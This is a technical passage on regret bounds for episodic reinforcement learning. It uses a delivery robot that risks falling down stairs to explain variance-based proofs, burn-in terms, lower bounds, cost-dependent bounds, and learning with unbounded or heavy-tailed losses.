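The cap on total reward matters most here, because it bounds the variance. If a fall loses the owner as much as 1,000 perfect deliveries earn, crossing the landing returns 1 or −1,000, and the variance is about 250,000 instead of ¼. Regret scales with the square root of the variance, so it grows by a factor of 1,001, the same $1+C$ that comes from rescaling the rewards. Zhang and colleagues (2022) note more generally that their regret scales with the bound on total reward. If the loss has no bound, the variance may be infinite, and the argument does not apply.

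The learner does not follow one fixed policy, so the published proofs need a little more. They measure the variance of the optimal values $V^*$ along the path the learner actually takes. Zhang and colleagues (2020) write each step's variance as a difference of squares and let neighbouring steps cancel, which leaves

$$\sum_{h=1}^{H} \mathrm{Var}_h \;\le\; \text{noise} \;+\; 2\sum_{h=1}^{H}\bigl(V^*_h(s_h) - Q^*_h(s_h,a_h)\bigr) \;+\; 2\sum_{h=1}^{H} r_h,$$

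where $Q^*_h(s,a)$ is the value of taking action $a$ now and acting optimally afterwards. The middle sum is what the learner lost by choosing worse actions, which is the episode's regret on average. The last sum is at most 2 because the rewards add up to at most 1. The step from squares to plain differences also requires that no value exceeds 1 and no reward is negative, so the derivation uses both halves of the assumption.

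Zhou and colleagues bound the total for all $K$ episodes by $2K + 16\ln(1/\delta)$. For the robot, this is about 2 million, a small improvement on the 5 million from the obvious bound. With 2,000 steps per episode, the obvious bound would be 500 million and theirs would still be about 2 million.

There is one more complication, and it produces MVP's burn-in term. The bonuses contain the variance of the learner's own estimates, and these differ from the optimal values by an amount that depends on the bonuses. The sum of all bonuses, $B$, therefore appears on both sides of the inequality. The learner also computes its estimates from the same data as its transition probabilities, so the proof has to control the error in each of the $S$ next-state probabilities separately, and this puts an extra factor of $S$ under one of the roots. Up to constants and logarithms, the result is

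$$B \;\lesssim\; \sqrt{SAK} + \sqrt{S^2A\cdot B} + S^2A.$$

The middle square root is at most $(S^2A + B)/2$. Subtracting $B/2$ from both sides and doubling shows that $B$ is at most about $2\sqrt{SAK} + 3S^2A$, which is MVP's theorem apart from the logarithms.

### How the logarithm of H enters, and how it goes

One logarithm in MVP's bound comes from the noise term in the variance formula. That term's size depends on the variance of the squared values, which MVP's proof bounds through the fourth powers, then the eighth, and so on for about $\log H$ rounds. The proof by Zhang and colleagues (2022) stops after one round, because squaring a random number between 0 and 1 multiplies its variance by at most four. They call this source of the logarithm relatively simple to remove.

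Visit counts are harder to handle because the learner can take some actions $H$ times in one episode, for instance by waiting in the loading bay. Over the whole run the count for such a state-action pair can climb from 1 to $KH$, and the sum of inverse counts then grows with $\log(KH)$. The dependence on $H$ disappears if the learner has, early on, collected a number of samples of each pair comparable to the most it could collect in one episode, because the sum depends on the ratio between late and early counts. Suppose episodes last a billion steps and the robot spends the whole first episode waiting. The count is a billion after that episode and at most $10^{15}$ after a million episodes, so it doubles about 20 times. With longer episodes both counts grow in proportion, and the number of doublings stays the same.

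The 2022 algorithm spends a first stage of about $\sqrt{S^9A^3K}$ episodes collecting these samples. During this stage the learner ignores the reward, plans routes to the pairs it has sampled too little, and tries to sample them as often as possible. It skips only pairs so hard to reach that missing them hardly matters. The foot of the stairwell is easy to reach, so the robot tries to sample all ten actions there. The proof counts each of these episodes as a loss of at most 1 and adds the total to the regret, so a billion wrecked episodes count as a billion lost deliveries and nothing more. For the robot's million episodes, the stage is a thousand times longer than the whole run.

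Zhou and colleagues do not use a separate stage. Their learner makes an optimistic plan for all but a short final part of the episode and follows it. If it reaches a state-action pair that it has not sampled enough, it abandons the plan and collects samples for the rest of the episode. The unplanned final part guarantees that enough steps remain. Leaving it out of the plan loses little value. A lemma shows that when an episode is much longer than the number of states $S$, cutting off one $m$-th of it lowers the best possible value by at most about $2S/m$.

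The last source of $\log H$ is that the learner uses one estimate of the transition probabilities with $H$ different sets of values, and the error has to be small for all of them. The sets differ because the value of a state depends on how many steps are left, even though the transition probabilities are the same at every step. The usual method is a union bound over the $H$ sets, which puts $\log(H/\delta)$ in the bonus to keep the total chance of failure below $\delta$. Bounding the error in every transition probability separately avoids this $\log H$ but adds a factor of $S$.

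Monotonicity can avoid this problem. Since no reward is negative, an extra step can never make a state worth less. For the robot, standing in the loading bay is worth 0.8 with six or more steps left, 0.5 with three to five, and nothing with fewer, so the value changes only twice, however long the episode. In general, a state's value can change many times, but it never rises as the steps run out. Zhou and colleagues round every value down to a multiple of some small $\epsilon$. The rounded value of each state can then drop at most $1/\epsilon$ times, so at most $1 + S/\epsilon$ of the $H$ sets of values are different. With ten states and $\epsilon = 0.01$, that is at most 1,001 different sets.

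Simple rounding can create variance. Two next states worth 0.4999 and 0.5001 have almost no variance between them, but after rounding they are worth 0.49 and 0.50. To avoid this, the proof rounds only the values that lie more than $2\epsilon$ from the average and treats the rest separately. This raises the number of different sets to at most $4S/\epsilon^2$, or 400,000 for the robot. Only the logarithm of this number matters, but a 20-step episode has only 20 sets without rounding, so rounding helps only for very long episodes.

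The values near the average still contribute some variance, which the proof has to count with an extra factor of $S$. This variance also has a limit that does not depend on $H$. In one episode, the gaps between the value of each state the learner reaches and the value it could expect add up to at most $2S$ on average. The small gaps therefore contribute a variance of at most about $10\epsilon S$ per episode. With the extra factor of $S$ and the choice $\epsilon = 1/S^2$, the total is at most about 10 per episode for any number of states, so the leading term keeps its form.

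The monotonicity argument needs a reward that does not depend on the step. The argument fails if the owner gives the robot a bonus for being upright at the end of the episode. If the robot stands somewhere it might slip at any moment, its chance of earning the bonus rises as fewer steps remain, and the value of the state rises with it.

The summary version of the 2026 theorem also omits some conditions. The full statement requires at least 200 states, at least eight actions and episodes long enough to hold the reserved part. With 200 states, eight actions and a million episodes, the minimum length is about eight trillion steps per episode. For shorter episodes, MVP's bound is enough, since the base-2 logarithm of eight trillion is only about 43.

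### When the confidence bounds fail

All of this holds with probability at least $1-\delta$. In the remaining cases some confidence bound has failed, and only the trivial bound is left: the regret is at most $K$, because an episode cannot lose more than 1. The expected regret over all cases therefore satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Regret}(K)] \;\le\; \text{(high-probability bound)} + \delta K.$$

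With $\delta = 0.01$ and a million episodes, the extra term is 10,000, as large as the benchmark. Choosing $\delta = 1/K$ reduces it to 1 but increases the logarithm in the bonus from 21 to about 30, which raises MVP's leading term by a fifth.

If an episode can lose up to $C$ more than the missed delivery, the extra term becomes $\delta K(1+C)$, or roughly $\delta KC$. For a fall as bad as 1,000 missed deliveries and $\delta = 0.01$, this is about 10 million. The owner can again make it small by choosing $\delta = 1/(K(1+C))$, which raises the logarithm from 30 to 37. So when $C$ is finite and known, the failure event adds little to the bound, and most of the increase comes from the factor $1+C$ in the leading term.

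An owner cannot choose $\delta$ to offset $C$ when $C$ is unknown or unbounded. If the owner sets $\delta$ for a cost of 1,000 and the cost turns out to be a billion, the corresponding term in the expected regret is about a million instead of 1. If $C$ has no finite limit, no positive $\delta$ puts a finite limit on $\delta C$, and the methods that produce these bounds never bring $\delta$ down to zero. The high-probability version of the theorem still holds, but with probability $\delta$ it places no limit on the number of falls.

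### What the burn-in term means for a million episodes

Without logarithmic factors, MVP's burn-in term looks small for the robot, at $S^2A = 1{,}000$ against a leading term of 10,000. The 2026 theorem's burn-in term is $S^8A^3 = 10^{11}$, which is 100,000 times the number of episodes. The 2022 bound, $\sqrt{S^9A^3K}$, is $10^9$.

A robot that falls in every episode loses the 0.8 it could have earned at the mailroom each time, or 800,000 over the million episodes. The 2022 and 2026 bounds are both far above 800,000, so neither rules out a fall in every episode. The 2026 bound drops below 0.8 per episode only after more than $10^{11}$ episodes, and the 2022 bound only after more than $10^{12}$. At one delivery a minute, a million episodes take about two years and $10^{11}$ take about 190,000 years. The leading term of the 2026 bound, which matches the bandit benchmark, exceeds the burn-in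 term only after $S^{15}A^5$, or $10^{20}$, episodes.

Zhou and colleagues explicitly assume in their proof that $K$ is at least $1000\,S^2A\ln(1/\delta)$, with a very small $\delta$. For fewer episodes, they state only that the regret is at most $K$. With the robot's numbers, only this bound applies for roughly the first 50 million episodes. Their bonus is also much larger than MVP's. With their constants, the estimated value of driving down the stairs would stay at the maximum until the robot had done so more than a million times. These constants are impractical, but the proof does not cover smaller ones.

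MVP's guarantee is much better, but the figures of 1,000 and 10,000 leave out the logarithms. With these included and a success probability of 99 per cent, the leading term is about 224,000 and the burn-in term about 503,000. The total of 727,000 must then be multiplied by a constant that the theorem does not state. If this constant is 1.1 or more, MVP's bound does not rule out a fall in every episode either. The constants in the bonus alone are 51 and 60. At a hundred million episodes the same expression gives 3.2 million, compared with 80 million for a robot that always falls, so the bound rules out that outcome if the constant is below 25.

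The burn-in term also depends on the cap. In the 2026 proof, it comes largely from episodes in which the learner reaches a pair it has not sampled enough and abandons its plan. The proof counts each of these episodes as losing a full return. With a penalty of 1,000 deliveries for a fall, that loss is 1,001 per episode, and the burn-in term grows to $10^{14}$.

Nobody knows whether a burn-in term of this kind is necessary. Zhang and colleagues (2020) note that it disappears when the learner can sample any state and action directly, as in a simulator, without having to reach it first. Zhou and colleagues leave open whether $S^8A^3$ can be shrunk or removed, in which case learning in long tasks would be no harder than in a bandit even over few episodes. They also leave open whether every learner needs a burn-in of, say, $S^{1+\alpha}A$ for some positive $\alpha$, which would mean that long tasks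 are harder in the early phase.

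## Lower bounds and cost-dependent bounds: how many fatal episodes are permitted

The owner of the delivery robot wants to know how often it will fall down the stairs. Regret measures lost reward, which is easiest to convert into falls if an episode with a fall returns 0 and every other episode returns 1. So suppose that a delivery to the mailroom earns a reward of 1, the same as one to the front desk, and that the robot always either delivers or falls. The best policy never falls, so any other policy's regret in an episode is its probability of falling. A regret of 10,000 after a million episodes therefore means about 10,000 falls, with random variation of around a hundred. At one episode a minute, that is about fourteen falls a day for almost two years.

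After a hundred million episodes, the benchmark permits about 100,000 falls, ten times as many, although only one episode in a thousand then ends in a fall.

With the robot's real rewards, the same regret permits more falls. Driving straight at the stairs loses the 0.8 the robot would have earned at the mailroom, so a regret of 10,000 permits 12,500 such falls. Crossing the wet landing loses 0.3 on average and ends in a fall half the time, so each fall adds only 0.6 to the regret and the limit rises to about 16,700.

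The number of permitted falls is much higher when the dangerous route is almost as good as the safe one. If the robot slipped on the landing with a probability of 21 per cent, the crossing would be worth 0.79, only 0.01 less per episode than the safe route. A robot that crossed in all million episodes would have a regret of exactly 10,000 and would fall about 210,000 times. In the five-step version of the task, where crossing is the best policy, there is no limit on the number of falls.

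### What the hard instances hide

Theorists prove the $\sqrt{SAK}$ lower bound using problems that contain no avoidable disasters, so the bound does not show that thousands of falls are unavoidable.

In a contextual bandit with ten states and ten actions, suppose that in each state nine actions give a reward of 1 with probability 0.5 and the tenth does so with probability 0.51. A million episodes are only just enough to detect a difference of 0.01, so the learner spends much of the run on worse actions and loses 0.01 in expected reward each time. Choosing at random in all million episodes would give an expected regret of 9,000.

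If a return of 0 counts as a fall in this example, an agent that knows the best actions still falls 490,000 times, and the learner that chooses at random falls 499,000 times. The lower bound concerns the 9,000 extra falls, which are hard to avoid because the other 490,000 make it hard to tell which actions are better.

For long episodes, *Settling the Sample Complexity of Online Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) uses a problem with two states, one of which gives more reward than the other. In the lower-reward state, one action has a slightly higher chance, by $1/H$ per step, of leading to the higher-reward state. The learner can always get back to the higher-reward state, so no action is fatal. Another construction in the paper has a dead end, a "dumb state" that gives no reward, but the learner enters it with a fixed probability on the first step, whatever action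 it takes. The best policy enters it equally often, so these episodes add nothing to the regret.

If the best action never fails, a single failure is enough to rule an action out. An action that fails one time in a hundred first fails after about 100 tries on average, whereas telling a 50 per cent failure rate from a 51 per cent one takes about a hundred times as many.

### Errors that no learner can avoid

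A learner that starts with no knowledge of its environment cannot avoid some fatal errors. Zhang and colleagues prove this with a problem they call a hard chain. At each step, one action gives a reward and lets the learner continue, while all the others send it to a dumb state for the rest of the episode. The learner cannot tell in advance which action is right, and the right action can differ from step to step.

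If the right actions are placed at random among ten, a learner makes 4.5 wrong choices on average before it finds the right one, whatever order it tries them in, and each wrong choice ruins an episode. A chain of 20 steps therefore takes 90 ruined episodes on average. Ten states are enough for five such chains, each with its own starting state, which brings the average to 450 ruined episodes. No algorithm does better on average. The learner cannot avoid the risk by waiting, because waiting is one of the ten actions and may be fatal.

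The regret is smaller than the number of episodes with a fatal error. If each step gives a reward of 1/20, an error on the last step loses only 1/20. The 450 fatal errors happen halfway through the episode on average, so their total regret is about 236.

The same actions are dangerous for the robot at every step, so it does not have to learn each step separately. Learning a chain through nine places and one dead end takes about 40 ruined episodes on average and 81 at worst. For tasks in which every action always has the same result, Zanette and Brunskill give a similar bound of at most on the order of $SA$ episodes, or 100 here.

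In the office building, a robot that knew the loading bay was safe could avoid every fall by staying in it. Falls are unavoidable only if the robot has to learn which routes lead to a delivery.

### Actions that are only sometimes fatal

The argument about surely fatal actions carries over to actions that kill with some probability $p$. Let a fatal error cost $C$. The learner takes the action $1/p$ times on average before the first fatal error, and each try costs $pC$ on average. Its expected loss up to that point is

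$$\frac{1}{p}\cdot pC = C,$$

whatever $p$ is. With $C = 1{,}000$ and $p = 0.5$, the learner makes two tries on average at an expected cost of 500 each. With $p$ at one in a million, it makes a million tries at an expected cost of 0.001 each. Rarer dangers take longer to discover, and the two effects cancel.

Under the bounded total reward assumption, $C$ is at most 1, so the loss from discovering a dangerous action is at most one episode's reward. In the owner's units, that loss is 1,000. If the expected cost of a fatal error is infinite, the expected loss before discovery is also infinite.

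If a danger appears in each episode with probability $p = 10^{-6}$, there is a 37 per cent chance that the learner never sees it in a million episodes, and the expected loss over the run is about $0.63\,C$.

One fatal error is enough evidence to drop an action only if the learner knows that some other action never fails. The learner can then stick with each action until it fails and never choose it again. In a contextual bandit with ten states and one perfect action in each, this rule leads to at most 90 failures over any number of episodes. Dann and colleagues' proof that a learner must keep returning to abandoned options does not apply here, because it depends on the possibility that an abandoned option is better, and nothing is better than a certain return of 1.

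The rule breaks down if no action is perfect, because the learner eventually drops them all. Suppose the best action fails with probability $q$ and the learner has to compare failure rates. After $n$ tries, its estimate of a rate near $q$ is accurate to about $\sqrt{q/n}$. If it spreads $K$ episodes evenly over $SA$ pairs and loses that much in each episode, the total is

$$K\sqrt{\frac{q\,SA}{K}} = \sqrt{SAKq}.$$

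For $q = 0.001$ and a million episodes, this is about 320 extra failures, compared with 10,000 in the worst case. For $q = 0$, the square-root term is zero.

The same safe record gives a weaker bound on expected loss when a failure is worse. After 1,000 crossings without a fall, the 95 per cent upper confidence bound on the failure rate is about 0.3 per cent. If a fall loses the robot 1,000 deliveries, a rate of 0.3 per cent still means an expected loss of three deliveries per crossing. The robot needs about 3,000 safe crossings to bring this bound below one delivery, or about $3C$ if a fall loses $C$ deliveries.

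### Bounds that shrink with the best policy's cost

Theorists have turned this calculation into regret bounds for whole tasks. They call them small-loss bounds and state them in terms of costs, which the learner tries to keep low. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *The Benefits of Being Distributional*, give the general form as

$$\mathrm{poly}(d,H)\sqrt{K\,V^*} + \mathrm{poly}(d,H)\log K,$$

where $V^*$ is the lowest expected cost that any policy can achieve in an episode, $d$ measures the size of the problem, and "poly" stands for some polynomial. The costs of one episode add up to at most 1. If the best policy has no cost, only the logarithmic term remains.

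Similar bounds for rewards are of little use against fatal errors. They replace $\sqrt{K}$ by $\sqrt{KV^*}$, where $V^*$ is the best expected reward, so they help only when that reward is small. For the robot, whose best value is 0.8, they lower the bound by about a tenth. Wang and colleagues (2023) explain the difference between rewards and costs with the extreme cases. If the best reward is 0, all policies are equally good and there is nothing to learn, but if the best cost is 0, other policies may still be disastrous.

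They prove an explicit bound for contextual bandits. Their learner estimates the whole distribution of each action's cost, and it chooses actions with a higher estimated cost less often. With probability at least $1-\delta$, its regret is at most

$$232\sqrt{A\,C^{\star} L\,\ln(1/\delta)} + 2300\,A\,\bigl(L + \ln(1/\delta)\bigr).$$

Here $C^{\star}$ is the total expected cost of the best actions over all $K$ episodes, and $L$ measures how hard the cost distributions are to learn. If the learner chooses among a finite number of descriptions of the costs, $L$ is at most the logarithm of that number. For example, if each of the 100 pairs of state and action has one of 100 possible failure rates, $L$ is at most about 460. If some action in each state never fails, the first term is zero and the second, with $L = 460$ and $\delta = 0.01$, is about 10.7 million. This bound does not grow with the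 number of episodes, but it is ten times the number of episodes in the robot's run.

For tasks with many steps, Zhang and colleagues (2023) prove a bound that is optimal up to logarithms. Their algorithm is a modified version of MVP. It uses only the latest half of the samples each time it updates its estimates. They allow the total cost of an episode to reach $H$ and the transition probabilities to change from step to step. With $c^*$ as the expected cost of the best policy, their regret bound is

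$$\tilde O\Bigl(\min\bigl\{\sqrt{SAH^2Kc^*} + SAH^2,\; K(H-c^*)\bigr\}\Bigr),$$

where $\tilde O$ hides constants and logarithms. Dividing by $H$ brings the largest total cost to 1. If $c$ is the best policy's cost on that scale, the first expression in the minimum becomes

$$\sqrt{SAHK\,c} + SAH.$$

The burn-in term, $SAH$, is 2,000 for the robot. Suppose again that an episode costs 1 if the robot falls and 0 otherwise, so that $c$ is the probability that the best policy falls. The bound then limits how many more times the learner falls than the best policy would, as the following table shows.

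| Best policy falls in | Its own falls, $10^6$ episodes | Extra falls permitted | Its own falls, $10^8$ episodes | Extra falls permitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no episode | 0 | 2,000 | 0 | 2,000 |
| 1 in a million | 1 | 2,045 | 100 | 2,450 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 3,400 | 100,000 | 16,100 |
| 1 in 10 | 100,000 | 16,100 | 10 million | 143,000 |

The permitted number of fatal episodes stops growing only in the first row. With a failure rate of one in a million, the growing term exceeds the burn-in term after two billion episodes. If the best policy's failure rate is above zero, its fatal episodes grow in proportion to the total number of episodes, and no regret bound limits them.

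Zhang and colleagues show that neither term can be much smaller. For a best cost of up to a quarter of the maximum, they construct problems on which every learner has regret of at least order $\sqrt{SAHKc} + SAH$ on the rescaled axis, given enough episodes. The burn-in term $SAH$ therefore reflects real errors like those in the hard chain, where a learner had to ruin 450 episodes on average.

The table omits very large constant and logarithmic factors. The proof of Zhang and colleagues' main theorem uses a factor of $4000\,(\log_2 K)^3$ multiplied by two more logarithms. For the robot's million episodes and a success probability of 99 per cent, the product is about 13 billion. If the cost-based bound carries a similar factor, it limits the number of falls only after about $10^{13}$ episodes.

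### Bounds that shrink with the variance

A second-order bound replaces the number of episodes under the square root with the total variance of the returns. Zhang and colleagues also prove a bound of this kind, which is $\sqrt{SAHK\sigma^2} + SAH$ after rescaling. Here $\sigma^2$ is the smaller of two measures of variance, each computed for the worst policy in the task. This does not help much for the robot, because the worst policy crosses the wet landing, and the bound is still about 24,000.

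Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Model-based RL as a Minimalist Approach to Horizon-Free and Second-Order Bounds*, prove a regret bound whose variance terms involve only the returns of the policies the learner follows. Their algorithm keeps a list of possible models of the environment and removes a model when the data become much less likely under it than under the best-fitting one. In each episode it follows the policy with the highest value under any remaining model.

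This learner also makes fatal errors while it narrows down the list. Suppose the list has 100 models of the office building, and in one of them driving at the stairs leads to the front desk with probability just above 80 per cent, which makes it a better choice than the mailroom. A model in which the robot always arrives would drop out after the first fall. But with $\delta = 0.01$ and a million episodes, the theorem's cut-off is a log-likelihood difference of 92, and each fall adds only about 1.6 to the difference for the 80 per cent model. The robot drives down the stairs about 58 times before that model drops out.

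Their theorem gives a regret of order

$$\sqrt{D\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathrm{Var}_k} + D,$$

where $\mathrm{Var}_k$ is the variance of the return under the policy of episode $k$. The factor $D$ contains two logarithms that grow slowly with $K$ and $H$, and for a task with finitely many states and actions it is $S^3A^2$ times these logarithms. The bound is nearly horizon-free.

It is possible to work out from this formula when the growing term vanishes. A return between 0 and 1 with average $V$ has a variance of at most $V(1-V)$, and so at most $1-V$. If the best policy always returns 1, then $1-V$ is the regret of that episode. The variances therefore add up to no more than the total regret $R$. Setting the theorem's constant to 1 gives

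$$R \le \sqrt{DR} + D, \qquad\text{and hence}\qquad R \le 2.62\,D.$$

A learner can have high variance only if it follows policies that sometimes fail. If the best policy never fails, following any of these policies adds to the regret. If the best policy has an expected cost of $c$, the same steps give the small-loss bound $R \le 2\sqrt{DKc} + 3D$.

The robot's mailroom route always returns 0.8 instead of 1. Crossing the landing has a variance of 0.25 and loses 0.3, so the variance is again no larger than the regret, and the growing term disappears if all the alternatives are of this kind. With a slip probability of 21 per cent, however, the crossing has a variance of 0.17 and loses only 0.01, and the limit rises from about $2.6\,D$ to about $18\,D$. The limit keeps rising as the average returns of the two routes get closer, and for near-ties the $\sqrt{K}$ term returns.

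If every action always has the same result, only $D$ remains, as Wang and colleagues (2024) state in a separate corollary.

For the robot, $S^3A^2$ is 100,000 and the two logarithms multiply it by about 400, so the burn-in term is about 40 million. The theorem therefore places no limit on the falls in the first million episodes. Ignoring logarithms, Zhang and colleagues' burn-in of $SAH$ is smaller than $S^3A^2$ for any horizon below 1,000 steps.

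The reason why rare failures are cheap to learn about lies in a lemma that Wang and colleagues (2024) use. For two distributions $f$ and $g$ of a return between 0 and 1, the averages differ by at most

$$4\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}_f\,\Delta(f,g)} + 5\,\Delta(f,g),$$

where $\Delta$ measures how easy it is to tell the distributions apart from samples. After $n$ samples, the learner can usually detect a difference $\Delta$ of about $1/n$, which gives the lemma the same shape as Bernstein's inequality. If $f$ is a return that never varies, the first term is zero and the averages can differ only by about $1/n$ instead of $1/\sqrt{n}$.

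### When a fall costs more than an episode

All these theorems assume a limit on the total cost of an episode. Wang and colleagues (2023) set it at 1 "without loss of generality", which is correct for any finite limit the designer knows. Zhang and colleagues' algorithm also needs the limit in advance, because it caps its value estimates at that limit and uses it to compute its bonuses.

The size of the limit matters less than in the worst-case bound. Let a missed delivery cost 1, a mailroom delivery 0.2 and a fall an additional $C$. The highest possible cost is $1+C$, and Zhang and colleagues' bound in the owner's units is

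$$\sqrt{SAHK\,c\,(1+C)} + (1+C)\,SAH,$$

where $c$ is again the expected cost of the best policy, now in the owner's units. The worst-case bound for the same setting, $(1+C)\sqrt{SAHK}$, grows in proportion to $1+C$. Here the term that grows with $K$ contains only its square root, as long as the best policy never falls and $c$ stays at 0.2.

With $C = 1{,}000$ and a million episodes, the growing term is about 630,000 and the burn-in term about 2 million, so the cost-based bound is about 2.6 million. The worst-case bound is about 45 million. Each fall adds about 1,000 to the regret, so the cost-based bound permits about 2,600 falls and the worst-case bound about 45,000. Without the extra cost for a fall, the cost-based bound would be 22,000. Each slip on the landing would then add only 0.6, so the bound would permit about 37,000 falls.

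A higher price therefore reduces the permitted number of falls, but only down to the burn-in. With $C$ at a million, the growing term permits about 20 falls and the burn-in term still permits 2,000, each charged at the full price. If the price is instead 1,000 deliveries per fall, those 2,000 falls are a loss of 2 million, while a robot that waits in the loading bay for a million episodes loses 800,000. After a hundred million episodes the waiting robot has lost 80 million, and the learner's bound is about 8 million.

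The second-order bound behaves similarly. Its growing term contains the variance in the owner's units and no separate factor for the largest cost, but its burn-in term is multiplied by $1+C$. A policy that falls once in a million episodes has a variance of about 1 when a fall costs 1,000 and about a million when a fall costs a million. Even with these refined bounds, a rare failure dominates the regret once its cost is high enough.

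## Proofs without a bound on the loss

Every regret bound so far requires somebody to name the largest possible loss in advance. The owner of the delivery robot may be unable to do that for one of three reasons, and it matters which one applies. The repair bill after a fall may have a fixed limit that the learner doesn't know. It may have no limit but still have a finite average, because enormous bills are rare enough. Or enormous bills may be so common that even the average is infinite.

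### What breaks in each case

Confidence bonuses can't be set correctly when the limit on the loss is unknown, because they have to grow in proportion to the range of possible returns. Suppose the landing is almost dry, so the robot slips once in 100,000 crossings, and a fall loses 5,000 deliveries. The crossing is worth about 0.95, more than the mailroom's 0.8. But the owner believes that a fall loses only 1,000, and the robot happens to slip on its second crossing. Its average is now about −2,500. A simplified bonus of $1/\sqrt{n}$ times the assumed range adds only 708, so the robot permanently abandons its best route. With the correct range, the bonus would be 3,536, and the robot would try again.

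The learner could raise its assumed range of costs whenever it sees a larger one, but it sees that cost only after incurring it, and a danger it has not met may be worse. Tarbouriech, Garcelon and colleagues (2019) find in *No-Regret Exploration in Goal-Oriented Reinforcement Learning* that unknown, random costs pose no major difficulty if the learner knows their range beforehand.

The average loss is harder to estimate when the losses are heavy-tailed, even if that average is finite. Suppose the chance of a loss above $x$ deliveries is $(333/x)^{1.5}$. The average loss is 1,000, but the variance is infinite, so Bernstein's inequality and the bound on an episode's total variance no longer help. The average of $n$ losses still converges, but its error shrinks like $n^{-1/3}$ instead of $n^{-1/2}$. With 10,000 trials for each pair of state and action, the rough calculation behind the bandit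 benchmark gives a regret of 46,000 instead of 10,000, before multiplying by the size of a typical loss. A single huge loss can also distort an ordinary average, so statisticians split the sample into groups, average each group and take the median of those averages.

Liaw and Plaut note that learning by trial and error remains valid for heavy-tailed bandits as long as every action's expected reward is bounded, because each trial then has a limited expected loss.

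Such a proof fails if the average loss from a fall is infinite. For example, if the chance of a loss above $x$ is $1/x$ for $x \ge 1$, half of all losses are below 2. But losses between 2 and 4 add about 0.69 to the average, those between 4 and 8 add another 0.69, and each further doubling adds the same amount, so the average is infinite. A single trial with any chance of a fall then has an infinite expected loss, whatever the learner does afterwards.

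An infinite expected loss can arise even if the expected loss in every situation is finite. The robot has only 100 pairs of state and action, so the largest of their expected losses is a limit for all of them. But if situations vary continuously, each can have a finite expected loss without any common limit. Liaw and Plaut study this case, in which the learner has the advantage of seeing the situation before it acts.

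### Committing or abstaining

Liaw and Plaut reduce the problem to one repeated choice. On each of $T$ rounds the learner observes an input $x$, which is a list of $n$ numbers. The inputs are drawn independently from a fixed distribution that the learner does not know. The learner then either commits, which means following a previously trained policy, or abstains. Abstaining always gives a reward of 0 and reveals nothing about what committing would have given. Committing gives an expected reward $r(x)$ of at most 1, with no lower limit, plus well-behaved noise. They bound the expected reward only from above because a single action can be a catastrophe but is rarely an enormous success.

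The origin, $x = 0$, stands for the conditions in which the policy was trained, and committing is worth something there: $r(0) > 0$. The distance $\lVert x \rVert$ from the origin measures how unfamiliar an input is. The reward may change only at a limited rate $L$:

$$|r(x) - r(x')| \le L\,\lVert x - x' \rVert.$$

Mathematicians call this Lipschitz continuity. It implies that the expected loss from committing on $x$ is at most $L\lVert x\rVert$, so a learner that knows $L$ can work out the worst case before it acts.

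Let $x$ be the depth of water on the landing in millimetres, and let a crossing be worth $1 - x$ to the robot. This is 1 on a dry floor, 0 at one millimetre and −9 at ten. The robot abstains by staying in the loading bay. Its regret is how much less it earns than a robot that knows these payoffs and crosses only when the water is less than a millimetre deep.

### Why the first trial can be too expensive

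A learner that always commits on the first round can have infinite expected regret, for example when the reward is $1 - L\lVert x\rVert$ and the inputs' average distance from the origin is infinite.

1. No round has negative regret, so the total is at least the regret of round one.
2. The best choice on round one earns at least 0, because abstaining earns 0.
3. Committing earns $1 - L\lVert x_1\rVert$, so the regret is at least $L\lVert x_1\rVert - 1$.
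4. The average of $L\lVert x_1\rVert$ is infinite, and so is the expected regret.

The argument still works if the learner commits with a fixed probability, since even a one-in-a-million chance of an infinite loss makes the expected loss infinite. It also works if the learner first abstains for a fixed number of rounds. The theorem covers standard bandit algorithms because they start by trying every action once.

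The theorem concerns an average, so a typical run can still have low regret. If the chance of water deeper than $x$ millimetres is $1/x$, half of all first crossings have a regret of at most 1. The average regret is infinite only because of rare floods. If the average depth is finite, the first crossing has a finite expected loss and the theorem does not apply.

Caution also has a limit. Suppose every input in a run of length $T$ lies at distance $T$ from the origin, so longer runs take place in less familiar conditions. Liaw and Plaut compare a good world, where committing is always worth 1, with a bad world, where it is worth $1 - LT$ on every input that occurs. Both worlds satisfy all the assumptions, and a fair coin decides which is real. The learner sees the same things in both until it commits, so its first commitment cannot depend on the coin.

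- If it ever commits, it is in the bad world half the time and loses $LT - 1$ there, for an average of at least $(LT-1)/2$.
- If it never commits, it is in the good world half the time and misses a reward of 1 on every round, for an average of $T/2$.

With $L = 1$ and a million rounds, the learner loses about 500,000 on average either way, so its regret grows in proportion to $T$ in at least one of the two worlds. The water would have to be a kilometre deep, which is unrealistic for a landing, but the theorem is about inputs in general. It depends on inputs that move further away as the run gets longer, and a cautious learner can do better when the distribution of inputs is fixed.

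### A region in which mistakes are affordable

Liaw and Plaut's algorithm always abstains outside a ball of radius $\ln T$ around the origin. It divides the ball into cubes with side length $T^{-1/(n+2)}$ and keeps an average reward for each cube. It stops committing in a cube once the sum of the average, a confidence margin and an allowance for variation within the cube falls below zero. A cube without data has an infinite margin, so the learner always commits the first time an input lands there.

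Inside the ball, the algorithm therefore takes risks as freely as any optimistic learner, and only the radius limits them. For a million rounds the radius is 13.8, so the robot never crosses in more than about 13.8 millimetres of water, and its expected loss on one crossing never exceeds about 13.8 deliveries. This limit replaces the cap of 1 and grows with the length of the run, but so slowly that a single mistake becomes negligible compared with the total.

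The robot's trusted region has about 1,400 cubes, which in one dimension are strips that each cover 0.01 millimetres of depth. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1, the robot may need six crossings to rule out the strip at ten millimetres, where each crossing loses 9. It may then need six more to rule out the strip at 10.01 millimetres, even though the limit on how fast rewards change implies that this strip is almost as bad. Liaw and Plaut mention this waste and leave reducing it to future work.

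The expected regret is at most of order

$$(L+\sigma^2)\,T^{\frac{n+1}{n+2}}(\ln T)^{n+1} \;+\; T\cdot\Pr\bigl(\lVert x\rVert \ge \ln T\bigr),$$

where $\sigma$ measures the noise. The first term covers mistakes inside the ball. Smaller cubes mean more of them to test, and larger cubes blur the boundary between good and bad inputs; the chosen side length balances the two. The second term covers the rewards that the learner may miss by abstaining outside the ball. For any fixed distribution of inputs, the share of inputs outside the ball tends to zero as the ball grows, so the average regret per round tends to zero as well.

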